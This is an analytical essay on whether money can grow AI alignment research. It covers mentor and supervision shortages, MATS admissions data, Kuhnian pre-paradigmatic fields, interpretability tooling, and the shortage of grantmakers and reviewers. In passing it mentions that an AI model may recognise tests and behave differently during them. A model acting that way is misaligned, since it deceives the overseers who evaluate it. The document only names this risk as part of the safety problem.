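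The interviewees said there were plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. Even with money available, a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before their supervision gets worse. Technical organisations therefore tended to hire experienced people who needed almost no supervision. They relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because a hiring mistake would use up supervision they couldn't spare.

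That leaves few places where a junior researcher can become a senior one. Each organisation's caution makes sense on its own, but their combined caution keeps *p* low for everyone. A fellowship helps somewhat, since a mentor can watch a newcomer work for several months. But interviewees said that three-month projects were often too short to tell who could work independently and who did well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. A funder could easily pay for those, but they would improve selection without training anyone.

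MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative analysis. It doesn't report how many interviewees named supervision as their main problem, and Teichman did the interviews and analysis alone. MATS trains junior researchers and asks for donations at the end of the report, so it benefits if people believe the field needs more training. Managers may also find it easier to say that they lack supervisors than that they could have organised supervision better. The finding could still be right, but the study is decent evidence only that employers believe they lack supervisors. It is much weaker evidence of how much more research they would produce with, say, two more supervisors each.

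Some large organisations said they had room for more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring. Training more mentors would not change those rules.

### Who is worth funding without a mentor?

A few years ago, the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano considered what share of people could do useful alignment work. Shah thought a grantmaking fund should support most people who could get into a machine-learning PhD at any university, and a similar number of others, such as strong programmers, if they had a good mentor and worked full-time. Mentors had useful ideas that ordinary, competent research could develop. But mentoring was scarce and mentors gave it to the strongest candidates, so he thought the weakest people in this group were not worth funding at the time.

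In Shah's account, whether someone is worth funding can depend on whether a mentor is available. A grantmaker may therefore be right to reject a grant without judging the applicant's ability. One more mentor would make several such people worth funding.

Christiano, thinking mainly of theoretical work, guessed that in the short term the standard was about as high as for a tenure-track post at a leading university. He attributed this largely to the shortage of mentoring and discussion, and expected a larger, healthier field to have useful work for many more people. He also thought more people could try working independently, though this was harder and suited people with unusual initiative.

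Some people doubt that newcomers need mentors so badly. A commenter on Steiner's article argued that while a field is unsure of its central questions, many people should explore different directions at once. They wouldn't have to wait for a supervisor, who might even do harm by fixing everyone's attention on one way of seeing the problem. Similarly, a commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* understood the camp, a training programme, to be designed to work without established mentors because they were so scarce.

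That could help a direction with only one or two mentors, where every trainee might otherwise inherit the same blind spots. But beginners working alone tend to repeat one another's mistakes, and someone has to read what they produce. Prizes for solving published problems also require an expert to judge the entries. Shah hoped that written material would eventually explain the field's main approaches well enough for people to work within them on their own. A direction with such material needs fewer mentors.

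### Too few mentors, or too few places?

MATS turns away most people who apply to be mentors, which suggests that the field doesn't simply lack people willing to mentor. It accepted all mentor applicants in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent for winter 2026. Kidd reports that applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications from fellows, which were growing 1.8-fold.

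For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS planned to take 80 fellows and received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who wanted about 223 fellows in total. Twelve advisers rated the applicants out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least seven, along with some who averaged between five and seven, to broaden the range of research. It set these cut-offs partly according to how many fellows it wanted, so it might have rejected an applicant rated 6.5 because they would have taught badly or because it had only 80 places.

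Money can buy more programme places. For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, plus housing and food. At those rates, stipends and computing for the other 143 fellows whom the mentors wanted would have cost about $6.2 million. That is little compared with the field's recent grants, though housing, offices and research managers would add to it. MATS has also increased the number of places by adding an autumn programme in 2026.

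The number of fellows per mentor has fallen as well. MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, or about three fellows per mentor. For summer 2026, it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Some mentors share fellows, so the second ratio understates how many fellows each mentor works with. Even so, the programme's mentors don't seem to have reached their limit.

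Yet MATS filled only 77 of its 80 places in winter 2024–25. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and the programme couldn't bring in enough replacements from the waiting list. Several other alignment fellowships also admit fewer people than they have room for. Late withdrawals could explain this, but the programmes may also have been unwilling to lower their standards for the last few places.

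Applications from fellows are harder to interpret. Kidd puts the acceptance rate at 33 per cent in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers to 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, a rate of 5.7 per cent. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 1,454 for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026. That is an average rise of 37 per cent a year, slower than Kidd's figure of 1.8-fold a year, but Kidd may have been counting unfinished applications too.

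A low acceptance rate shows that many people want places, but not how many of them could do good research, and someone who applies to five fellowships is counted in all five totals. One critic of Kidd's article thought the quality of the typical MATS fellow had been falling for several cohorts, and pointed out that a prestigious programme attracts more people who mainly want the prestige. Kidd said that coding-test scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had consistently improved. A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought that quality had fallen slightly, but that the fourth had more very weak fellows. These judgements may rest on different standards. The critic cared most about whether fellows understood and worried about the dangers of AI, and Kidd agreed that most mentors now cared more about skill in carrying out experiments.

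Rejection by MATS is weak evidence that someone lacks ability. In an analysis of three cohorts, MATS (2026) found that fellows' applications explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in their mentors' later ratings of them. The data cover only admitted applicants, so nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done.

MATS could have too many mentors while employers have too few. Meeting a fellow for the default 30 minutes a week takes about six hours over a three-month programme. Many researchers can spare that, especially when a manager handles the rest. Employing a junior researcher for three years and answering for their work is a much larger commitment. The fellowship figures suggest that short, part-time mentoring is limited mainly by the number of programme places, and the interviews suggest that longer supervision is limited by the number of senior people. If so, adding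 places alone would produce more people who have finished one project and can't find anyone to supervise their second.

### Small directions inside a growing field

Growth across the whole field is weak evidence of how fast a small research direction can grow. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety staff have grown by 21 per cent a year since 2010, which is coincidentally almost the same rate as in the mentor model. The study counts all staff, not just mentors. It also assumes that every organisation has always had its current number of staff, which makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low. Some of the organisations it includes grew by hiring experienced engineers, which an isolated group of theorists might find much harder.

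The fellowship figures have the same problem. MATS's theory track had 687 applicants for summer 2026, and 36 received offers. But applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 36 probably went to work on something else. In winter 2024–25, MATS accepted six of the 15 people who applied to mentor in "AI agency", the category closest to agent foundations. That category also included research on cooperation between AI systems and on learning human values.

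Only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, although MATS says it paid special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas. A surplus of interpretability mentors does little to help a student who wants to work on agent foundations. That field is small enough that a funder could ask each established researcher how many people they have trained to work independently, how many more they would take on, and what they would have to give up to do it.

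## How do vague problems and missing tools keep newcomers out?

A mentor can help a newcomer choose a question, but in some research directions experienced researchers disagree about what the main questions are. Newcomers may also need months to write basic software before they can run an experiment. In either case, a grant can pay people to join but leave them with little they can do.

### Before a field agrees on its questions

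Researchers often describe alignment, or parts of it, as "pre-paradigmatic". The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn argued that most scientists spend their careers on "normal science", which builds on a past achievement that the whole field accepts as a model. He called such an achievement a paradigm. It has to be impressive enough to win people over from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve.

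A paradigm suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and sets a standard for judging the solutions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry *Thomas Kuhn*. Someone doing normal science is a little like someone doing a crossword, in that they can expect the puzzle to have an answer, and whether they find it depends mainly on their own ability.

Before a field has a paradigm, its members can't take any of this for granted. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many theories of electricity as leading experimenters. Some thought attraction was basic, some gave repulsion equal weight, and others thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors. Each group could explain some effects and had trouble with the rest. Experimenters also couldn't tell which facts mattered. Hardly any early accounts mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces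 off again, because this seemed to have nothing to do with electricity.

Researchers who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did much to win over other electricians, and by about 1780 they could take the foundations of their subject for granted. Textbook writers could explain those foundations, so researchers could start where the textbooks ended. Electricians also designed much more specialised equipment because they knew what they wanted to measure. A paradigm can organise a field's work while still incomplete, as Franklin's theory did without ever quite explaining why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

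### Why an unsettled field is hard to expand

The ideas in Steiner's *How to turn money into AI safety?* include textbooks, larger training programmes and more organisations. In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that all of these are difficult in a pre-paradigmatic field, meaning one that has not yet agreed on its basic questions and methods.

In Wentworth's view, nobody knew how best to frame the alignment problem, which questions to ask or what they could safely ignore, so nobody knew what to put in a textbook. Training programmes had a similar problem because nobody knew which skills were crucial. If an existing degree taught the right mix, he argued, AI safety would already fit neatly into that subject. Organisations couldn't absorb many more people because they didn't understand the problem well enough to divide it into parts that people could work on in parallel.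 Working out how to divide it was part of their research, and even an experienced researcher who founded a new organisation would face the same difficulty.

The difficulty of working in parallel is probably the hardest obstacle for a funder to overcome. An aircraft maker can assign the wings and engines to different teams because it knows how they must fit together. If four theorists don't know what the parts of their problem are, hiring 36 more doesn't let them divide it up.

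Wentworth's point about textbooks seems too strong. He was sure that anything the field could write down would be insufficient, but electricians learned from Franklin's theory and improved it, even though it was insufficient too. The greater danger is that everyone learns the same mistake from an early textbook.

In a reply to Wentworth, the commenter who wanted many people to explore different directions at once thought these people could start without a standard textbook or training programme. The commenter suggested listing academic literatures that might be relevant and asking one researcher to master each. The resulting ideas could then be tested in a tournament, where one person would make a proposal, another would try to break it and a third would judge who had won.

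The commenter also thought that exploring broadly works best for people with good intuitions about what is promising. They would advise a beginning programmer to pick one approach almost at random and follow it in depth until their intuition developed. If so, broad exploration is a poor fit for a funder whose recruits are mostly beginners. Kuhn similarly doubted that anyone experimenting at random would have invented the Leyden jar. The people who tried to bottle electricity had a definite, partly wrong theory and took it seriously. So it may be better to fund several small groups, each committed to a different approach, than many people with no approach.

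Steiner had questions about the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 that he had no time to test, enough to keep perhaps one intern busy. He thought spare ideas like these were enough to train someone. Wentworth agreed that a variety of small projects made sense at the current scale, but he expected the approach to stop working with large sums of money, partly because applicants would try to please funders.

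### Turning a vague question into a problem

A problem statement describes a question precisely enough for an outsider to start work and recognize an answer. "How can we tell what goal an AI system has learned?" is an important question, but a mathematician or programmer new to alignment couldn't do much with it before deciding which systems to study, what a goal is, and what evidence would show that a system has learned a particular goal.

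Here is an invented version that newcomers could work on, adapted from a problem about small networks that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal there.

> A hundred pairs of small neural networks gather wood in a simple grid world where trees grow back quickly, and all of them earn almost the maximum reward. In a second world, where trees grow back slowly, one network in each pair cuts down the whole forest and the other leaves enough trees for it to recover. You may study 50 of the pairs in both worlds. You then get the 100 networks from the other pairs one at a time, in random order. Your task is to predict what each will do in the second world, using only its weights and its behaviour in the first. You succeed if you are right about at least 90 of the 100 and do clearly better than someone who never sees the weights.

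The objects are now 200 particular networks. The main assumption is that researchers can see a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but can't test it in the situation that worries them. The success condition lets two groups that have never met compare results. Guessing would get about 50 networks right, so getting 90 right can't be luck. The comparison with someone who never sees the weights matters because the networks might behave slightly differently even in the first world, and then nobody would need to look inside them.

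The precise version also leaves out a lot, because it replaces a network's goal with a single behavior in one new setting. A large language model may have several conflicting goals, or nothing that should be called a goal, and it may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Someone could also train a second network to spot the forest-destroyers from some pattern in their weights and get 95 right without learning anything about how networks represent goals. Requiring the same method to work on other tasks would help, but would make the problem much harder for a beginner.

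These losses can drive people away. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024), Daniel Tan explained that he was more interested in a model's goals and beliefs than in how it stores a particular fact. He considered it worthwhile to work out how a network does a certain kind of addition only if the methods also helped with those larger questions.

Kuhn thought this narrowness was usually worth it, because it makes scientists study a small part of nature in more depth than they otherwise would. But he was describing fields that already had a successful paradigm. In a research direction that doesn't have one yet, people who write precise problems are guessing which details matter, so a funder should probably want several competing versions of those problems.

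### Who builds the tools?

Even when the problem is clear, someone has to train and publish the 200 networks. Such research tools include datasets, software libraries, models that anyone can download, and benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing methods. Access to enough computing power is often just as important.

A field gains from a new tool if the tool saves its research groups more time in total than it takes to build. But a group that considers only its own work will build the tool only if the time saved on that work exceeds the time spent building. Suppose a tool takes six months to build and saves each group one month. In a direction with 30 groups, it would save 30 months in total, but any group that built it would lose five.

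In a direction with four groups, the tool would save only four months altogether, so it isn't worth six months of work even to a funder who cares about all the groups equally. It becomes worthwhile if it attracts at least three more groups. A funder therefore has to judge a tool partly by the people it might attract, who can't ask for it themselves.

Career incentives make the shortage worse. Another commenter on Steiner's article, a researcher with short-term funding, said everyone asked for textbooks and courses, but had never seen funders or employers give good work of that kind more weight than research. Time spent on it left less research to show in the next application, so the commenter had avoided the larger shared projects, even those they thought might matter most for the field.

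Money can easily fix some of these shortages. A commenter from a university safety laboratory wrote that the lab had no large computing cluster or research engineers, and that some of its projects had been waiting for more than a year. A good software engineer is also much easier to find than someone who can teach alignment theory. Bryce Meyer, who maintains a widely used interpretability library, introduced himself in *TransformerLens 2.0* as a software engineer with almost 15 years of experience in areas from embedded computing to software design.

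### How mechanistic interpretability became easier to enter

That library belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out, step by step, how a trained network produces its answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace its modern form to 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues set out to explain networks as circuits of understandable parts. Much of the early research was on image recognition, and researchers then turned to language models.

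Anthropic had an excellent in-house tool, Garcon, for studying the insides of models. When Neel Nanda left its interpretability team to do independent research, he "got extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", as he writes in the documentation of TransformerLens, the library he wrote in response. Free software was good for training and running models but offered little help with studying their insides. He put TransformerLens online in August 2022.

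TransformerLens lets a user load a language model, record any value inside it, and change or remove that value while the model runs. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model might predict "Mary". A researcher can switch off one component at a time to see which ones the prediction depends on. The results can be misleading, because in GPT-2 Small a later component can compensate for the loss of an important one. The library originally supported models similar to GPT-2 and now supports more than 9,000 models.

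Around the end of 2022, Nanda also published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, written mainly for newcomers. He rated each problem from A to D. A beginner who had learned the basics could finish an A problem, such as finding out how a small network sorts a fixed-length list, in a few days to two weeks. A D problem was an ambitious idea that still needed a lot of planning. An online table of the problems, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows that he rated 68 of the first 94 as A or B, meaning that beginners could attempt them.

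In January 2023, someone on the forum LessWrong asked for the simplest concrete unsolved problem in AI alignment. One respondent recommended Nanda's list, saying that many people had considered the direction promising for years, but an experienced researcher had set out specific problems with detailed guidance for newcomers only in the past couple of months.

Nanda's website Neuroscope also helped newcomers. It showed the text that most strongly activated each neuron in several language models, so people could look for interesting neurons without running anything themselves. Callum McDougall wrote tutorials for the training programme ARENA, with exercises and solutions that use TransformerLens. One guides students through replicating a well-known experiment on GPT-2. Much of this work needs only a small model and a free online notebook.

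The number of papers has grown quickly, though counts of the whole field depend heavily on what they include. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted papers by keyword at five leading AI conferences. The Web of Science figures come from *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), which searched that database of academic publications for "mechanistic interpretability".

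| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability papers at the five conferences | not given | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| All papers at the five conferences | 8,733 | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |
| Mechanistic interpretability publications in Web of Science | 3 | 9 | 23 | not given |

The topic's share of conference papers rose from about 11 in every 10,000 in 2023 to about 51 in 2025. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a collection of roughly 13,000 papers and research blogs, based on a much broader definition of the topic. Some of the growth is probably relabelling. Barez and colleagues write that several separate research communities had studied similar questions for years before gradually coming together under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

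### How much did the tools and problem lists matter?

Many other topics grew just as fast without Nanda's list or library. Khanbayov and Kurban give figures for ten topics, and between 2024 and 2025 eight of them grew faster than mechanistic interpretability, which grew 3.7-fold. Papers on reasoning grew 4.6-fold, for example, and papers on generating video grew 4.2-fold. The comparison shows that a topic in AI can grow this quickly for other reasons, but not that such growth is normal, because Khanbayov and Kurban chose these topics for their rapid growth. They suggest that mechanistic interpretability grew because the spread of language models created a demand to understand them, but they didn't test this.

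The timing also fits other causes better, at least for the largest jump. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey recounts how early researchers in the field ran into trouble because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2022, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* studied the possibility that this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. This started a search for practical solutions, and researchers soon adopted sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into a larger number of parts that are often easier to interpret. By mid-2024, they were using the method on models with billions of parameters.

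Nanda's list doesn't discuss sparse autoencoders. In July 2024, he added a note calling the list fairly out of date, and he no longer recommended it as a source of problems. The biggest rise in conference papers came the following year. The list can't have supplied the questions for most of those papers, though some of the researchers may have started with it.

There is also little direct evidence of people working through the list. Jay Bailey made a *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* so that people could find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. In the online table of the same problems, only five of the first 94 have any work or volunteer recorded, though recording is optional, so the true number is surely higher.

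The case for TransformerLens is better. Bilal Chughtai, Arthur Conmy and Stefan Heimersheim all used it for research in 2023. By January 2025, Conmy worked at Google DeepMind, Chughtai and Heimersheim worked at Apollo Research, and all three were helping to set the field's agenda. They co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and several universities, among others.

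Even here, the library's effect is hard to separate from Nanda's work as a mentor and collaborator. He co-wrote Chughtai's paper, and he is an author of five of the eight main research examples in the TransformerLens documentation. The library also benefited a lot from company investment, since he modelled its core features on Garcon.

On this evidence, the tools and the list probably made entry easier in 2022 and 2023, especially for people outside the large companies. Powerful models, company research teams and a few prominent papers seem more likely to explain the jump in 2025. A neglected direction that copied the library and the list but lacked those models, teams and papers would probably grow more slowly.

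### A field with borrowed methods

Mechanistic interpretability also had the advantage of being able to borrow many of its ideas from an older science. Sharkey argues that it has never been pre-paradigmatic, since nearly all its concepts, methods and standards come from computational neuroscience and earlier research on neural networks. Neuroscientists had long looked for the stimulus that makes a neuron respond most strongly, and disabled parts of a brain to see what changed. Interpretability researchers do much the same to artificial networks. They could also borrow a standard of success, since showing that a neuron responds to a particular celebrity counts as a contribution in both fields.

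Sharkey accepts that someone who sees interpretability as part of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. He is also dissatisfied with the paradigm it borrowed, which he says has produced limited progress in understanding brains. By mid-2025, he thought the field was entering a crisis, partly because nobody had a satisfactory definition of a "feature", the basic unit that sparse autoencoders are used to find.

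*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* is more pessimistic. It discusses a thought experiment about using these methods on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. Disabling its parts one at a time would not reveal how it is organised. If the same is true of language models, newcomers could have clear problems and good software and still produce facts that nobody can put together. Barez and colleagues write that the field's scope and standards are still evolving, and point to recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

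So a field can become easy to enter before its members agree on the foundations. Wentworth's argument is consistent with this, since it is about work on the core problems of alignment. But it means that a rising number of papers is poor evidence that those problems are getting easier.

### Mathematicians looking for a way in

Mathematicians seem willing to help with AI safety but unsure where to start. Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised a programme on the mathematics of AI safety at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute from 3 November to 12 December 2025. They wrote that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but "lack a clear entry point". One of the programme's main aims was to work out guiding questions with experts in AI. The organisers gave no figures for how many mathematicians were interested, and they had reason to be optimistic about the number.

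The talks took very different approaches. Marcus Hutter presented a theory of an ideal agent that can learn to act well in any unknown environment. Vanessa Kosoy gave a series of talks, several of them on how an agent should learn when none of its hypotheses is exactly right. Other speakers used algebraic geometry to study how neural networks learn. One session was called "Making sense of alignment agendas". In another, Edmund Lau, who helped lead the call for learning theory in the UK's Alignment Project, answered questions about the field. A newcomer would have to choose among these approaches before choosing a problem, and a background in one would be only partly useful in another.

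A talk by Ronan Hitchcock shows how much work it can take to make a question precise. He discussed the question "Is training Bayesian learning?", which asks whether training a neural network resembles updating beliefs by the rules of probability. The question is imprecise because "training" covers many algorithms and someone has to decide how close the resemblance must be. Hitchcock studied how long certain randomised algorithms stay near one solution before moving away. He derived results for two special classes of loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and then tried to restate the original question more precisely.

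Few people can write good problems, and they are often the same people a small research direction needs as mentors. Jacob Tsimerman's new institute will also need problems for the mathematicians it recruits. If each good problem takes an established theorist a month to write, 20 problems would take 20 months of research time, or five months from each of four theorists.

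## Who can judge the work, and why is money no substitute for them?

Funders would rely on the same people to judge proposals as to mentor newcomers and write good problems. In a research direction with four experts, perhaps nobody else can tell a promising proposal from a well-written bad one, and some of the proposals will come from those four. The funder can ask an outsider instead, but then has to know which outsiders to trust.

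### Paying for expertise you can't recognise

John Wentworth's essay *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) argues that someone who can't tell experts from pretenders can't buy expertise at any price. A higher offer attracts more of both without helping the buyer tell them apart.

Suppose a museum needs its guidebook translated into Finnish, but none of its staff read Finnish. It offers $1,000 and receives five translations, one of them good. If it offers $20,000, it may receive a hundred, including several good ones, but the staff still can't tell which they are. Even if the museum paid for all of them, it wouldn't know which to print. It could, however, test each translation by giving it to a Finnish visitor and seeing whether the visitor finds the right room.

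A test like that works when anyone can recognize success. In 2004, DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert, and no vehicle finished. A year later it offered $2 million, and five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The agency could judge the vehicles by whether they finished, without having to assess their software.

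Some alignment work can be checked by the people who use it. Users of an interpretability library soon find out whether it runs, and a company can measure whether a new training method makes its current model follow instructions more often. But the company can't measure in the same way whether the method will still work on a later model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a funder can know that a theorem follows from its assumptions without understanding the argument. But the funder still needs someone to judge whether the theorem is useful. For example, a theorem might show that a certain kind of learner never changes its goal, provided it has unlimited computing time. Experts in alignment theory could agree that the proof is correct but disagree about whether it matters for real systems.

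A funder might instead trust people whose earlier choices turned out well. This requires a long record, because luck has a large effect on short ones. Suppose 20 people with no judgement each pick ten projects at random from a large pool in which one project in ten is good. There is a 77 per cent chance that at least one of them will pick three or more good projects. A funder who hires the person with the best record may well be hiring the luckiest. Somebody also has to judge afterwards which projects were good, and in alignment that can take years.

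Funders can pay for other people's judgement. Lightcone Commons, a platform that has decided its first round of grants, lets funders defer to evaluators who vet applications and look for new projects. It advertises evaluators with "strong track records". A donor who uses it needs to recognise a few good evaluators instead of many good researchers, which is surely easier but still requires the donor to assess whose judgement is good.

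More time with each applicant would help too. In *How to turn money into AI safety?*, Steiner imagined grantmakers talking with an applicant every day for a week instead of for one hour, or spending four days on a single proposal and coming back with suggestions. A funder working this way would begin to resemble a research centre. Steiner thought research groups might already assess individuals better than funders assess groups, so some intriguing work that is hard to evaluate would happen inside organisations and never win its own grant. A neglected direction may have no organisation large enough to support such work.

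Steiner advised people without a reputation to start something easy to understand and verify. His example was the hotel where he was staying, which housed people working on charitable causes. He could explain it in ten seconds and prove with photographs that it existed. The advice is sensible for a founder, but a funder who relies on it will pay for whatever is easiest to check. Steiner noted that organisations can spend money faster on goods and services than on new staff, but he still thought researchers were much better value than a bigger facilities budget.

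### What a larger fund attracts

Suppose a fund receives 100 proposals, ten of them good. Its reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. The fund therefore makes 26 grants, and eight of them, or 31 per cent, go to good projects.

The fund then announces that it has much more money, and another 400 proposals arrive. Only 2 per cent of these are good, because most people with good ideas had already applied. The reviewer is as accurate as before, but now only 13 per cent of the grants go to good projects.

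If *p* is the share of proposals that are good, *s* the share of good proposals that the reviewer accepts and *f* the share of bad ones, then the share of grants that go to good projects is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *s* is four times *f*, so the review quadruples the odds that a project is good. Odds of 10 to 90 become 40 to 90, and odds of 18 to 482 become 72 to 482. The extra money changed the pool of proposals but did not make the reviewer more accurate.

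| Proposals | Review | Grants | Good projects funded | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, of which 10 good | One reviewer | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| 500, of which 18 good | The same reviewer, equally accurate | 111 | 14 | 13% |
| 500, of which 18 good | The same reviewer in a hurry, accepting 60% of good and 30% of bad | 155 | 11 | 7% |
| 500, of which 18 good | Two reviewers who must agree | 31 | 12 | 37% |

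The larger fund pays for about six more good projects. If each grant is $100,000, these cost about $1.3 million each, including the bad grants made along the way, compared with $325,000 each for the first eight. Whether the extra projects are worth that much depends on the funding bar, and on whether bad projects only waste money or also take up mentors' time.

A second reviewer would more than repair the damage, but if the second reads everything the first accepts, the two will read about 611 proposals between them, six times as many as before. Adding a reviewer also helps this much only if the two make different mistakes. If both are impressed by the same polished writing, they will approve many of the same bad proposals.

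The result depends on the guess that the new proposals are worse. If 10 per cent of them were good, as in the original pool, the share would stay at 31 per cent. That could happen if strong researchers had been ignoring the fund because they considered it too small.

### Do applicants change to please the funder?

Wentworth expected applicants to adapt to the money on offer, whereas in the example they write the same proposal however much there is. In the discussion under Steiner's article, he described spending a lot of money as applying optimisation pressure, whether or not the funder intends it. A funder who doesn't know what good work looks like will by default select for something else, which Wentworth thought would be skill at impressing the decision-makers. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it.

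A commenter replied that scarce money does this even more. Each rejection makes applicants a little less idealistic, and they start to wonder what grantmakers want and whether to change to fit. On this view, the pressure is roughly proportional to the number of rejections, so it falls as funding grows. If the United Nations gave everyone a basic income, nobody would have to please a grantmaker and people would work on whatever seemed best.

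Scarce funding mostly puts pressure on researchers already in the field, while abundant funding brings in people who would otherwise have done something else, including some who mainly want the money. Scarcity may be worse for a neglected direction, because its researchers can improve their chances of a grant by switching to a fashionable topic. The funder will then see a field in which hardly anyone wants to do the neglected work.

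Another commenter wanted funders to give away more money, checking only that a project was really about safety and that the applicant wasn't a fraud. Some of the work would be great, the commenter argued, and people would forget or ignore the rest. The reply was that this depends on the field recognising mediocre work, which alignment has no reliable way to do. It has forum post scores and the public opinions of high-status researchers, but people who want funding have reason to cultivate both.

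This disagreement strongly affects how much vetting a field needs. If later readers can sort good work from bad, a funder can tolerate many mistakes. If they can't, bad work will attract followers and shape the next round of proposals. Sorting is probably easier in experimental work, where another group can repeat a result, than in alignment theory.

Someone else in the discussion suggested requiring a pay cut, which would discourage people who only want money. Any funder could easily test motive this way, but it doesn't test ability, and it would make recruiting harder in a research direction that already has too few people.

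### The shortage of grantmakers

Most of this judging falls to grantmakers, who find, assess and recommend grants. They either assess the applications that arrive, which is called passive grantmaking, or decide what project is missing and recruit someone to start it, which is called active grantmaking. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He called this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. If it is right and those people have to distribute the roughly $1.8 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, each is responsible for $30 million to $60 million on average.

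Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject plausibly good proposals, or leave them waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of its AI teams, gave a similar account two months later in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). He said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving routinely hired fewer new grantmakers in its hiring rounds than it had planned to.

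Coefficient Giving had also closed a call for proposals to free staff for active grantmaking, which Muehlhauser said takes "far more staff capacity per dollar moved". His team saw dozens of gaps that no good application had filled, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and additional specialised auditors. To fill one, a grantmaker has to work out what is needed, find a founder and help them start quickly. Coefficient Giving has since advertised for such founders through its *Project Tailwind*.

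Muehlhauser's article was a job advertisement, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. He wrote that the deadline had moved to 24 May because too few people had applied. A month after that deadline, an anonymous commenter posted what they said was the rejection email for the same jobs, and it mentioned over 1,500 applications. The commenter took the contrast as proof that the shortage was imaginary.

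The number of applicants is only limited evidence that good grantmakers are available. A funder can have 1,500 applicants and still find few with good judgement, just as a fellowship can reject most applicants while employers complain that they can't find senior researchers. Muehlhauser said Coefficient Giving doesn't hire below a high bar, partly because managers' time is scarce too. Commenters questioned that choice. One argued that if managers are the problem, it should hire more of them, and another doubted that saving managers' time could justify leaving millions unspent. Choosing grantmakers is also hard in the same way as choosing researchers. A team that sets its bar too high will rarely find out, because it never sees the grants that rejected applicants would have made.

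Marcus Abramovitch used rough arithmetic to check whether grantmakers are in short supply. He guessed that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and 50 made grants, which is 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten people, each grantmaker handles fewer than three organisations, and many grants are renewals that shouldn't need much review. Many of the 1,400 work at companies or in government and need no grants.

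A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the more useful comparison was with people who could work on AI safety if funded. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and argued that if there is plenty of money and too few good projects, some grantmakers should perhaps run projects themselves.

Aaron Scher was similarly doubtful, because nearly everyone thinks their own team needs more people. He expected active grantmaking to be very hard, so he would want evidence that it works before joining it. Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate grants less thoroughly. Hazell replied that AI safety funders were already investigating them less thoroughly than a year earlier. Other fields pay outside experts to review proposals part-time, but in a small research direction these experts are likely to be the applicants' colleagues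 or rivals.

### Could good organisations take the money today?

Scott Alexander, a writer who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker, couldn't see why money had to sit in an account. In the comments under lukeprog's article, he named five organisations he thought could each use an extra $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He offered them as quick examples, not as the result of careful study.

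Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people who know the field but may not have six years of experience in AI safety. They investigate for a month or two and direct millions of dollars, relying mostly on common sense about which organisations seem good and short of money. Alexander thought Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works, and he wanted to know if it doesn't, so that he could stop supporting the fund.

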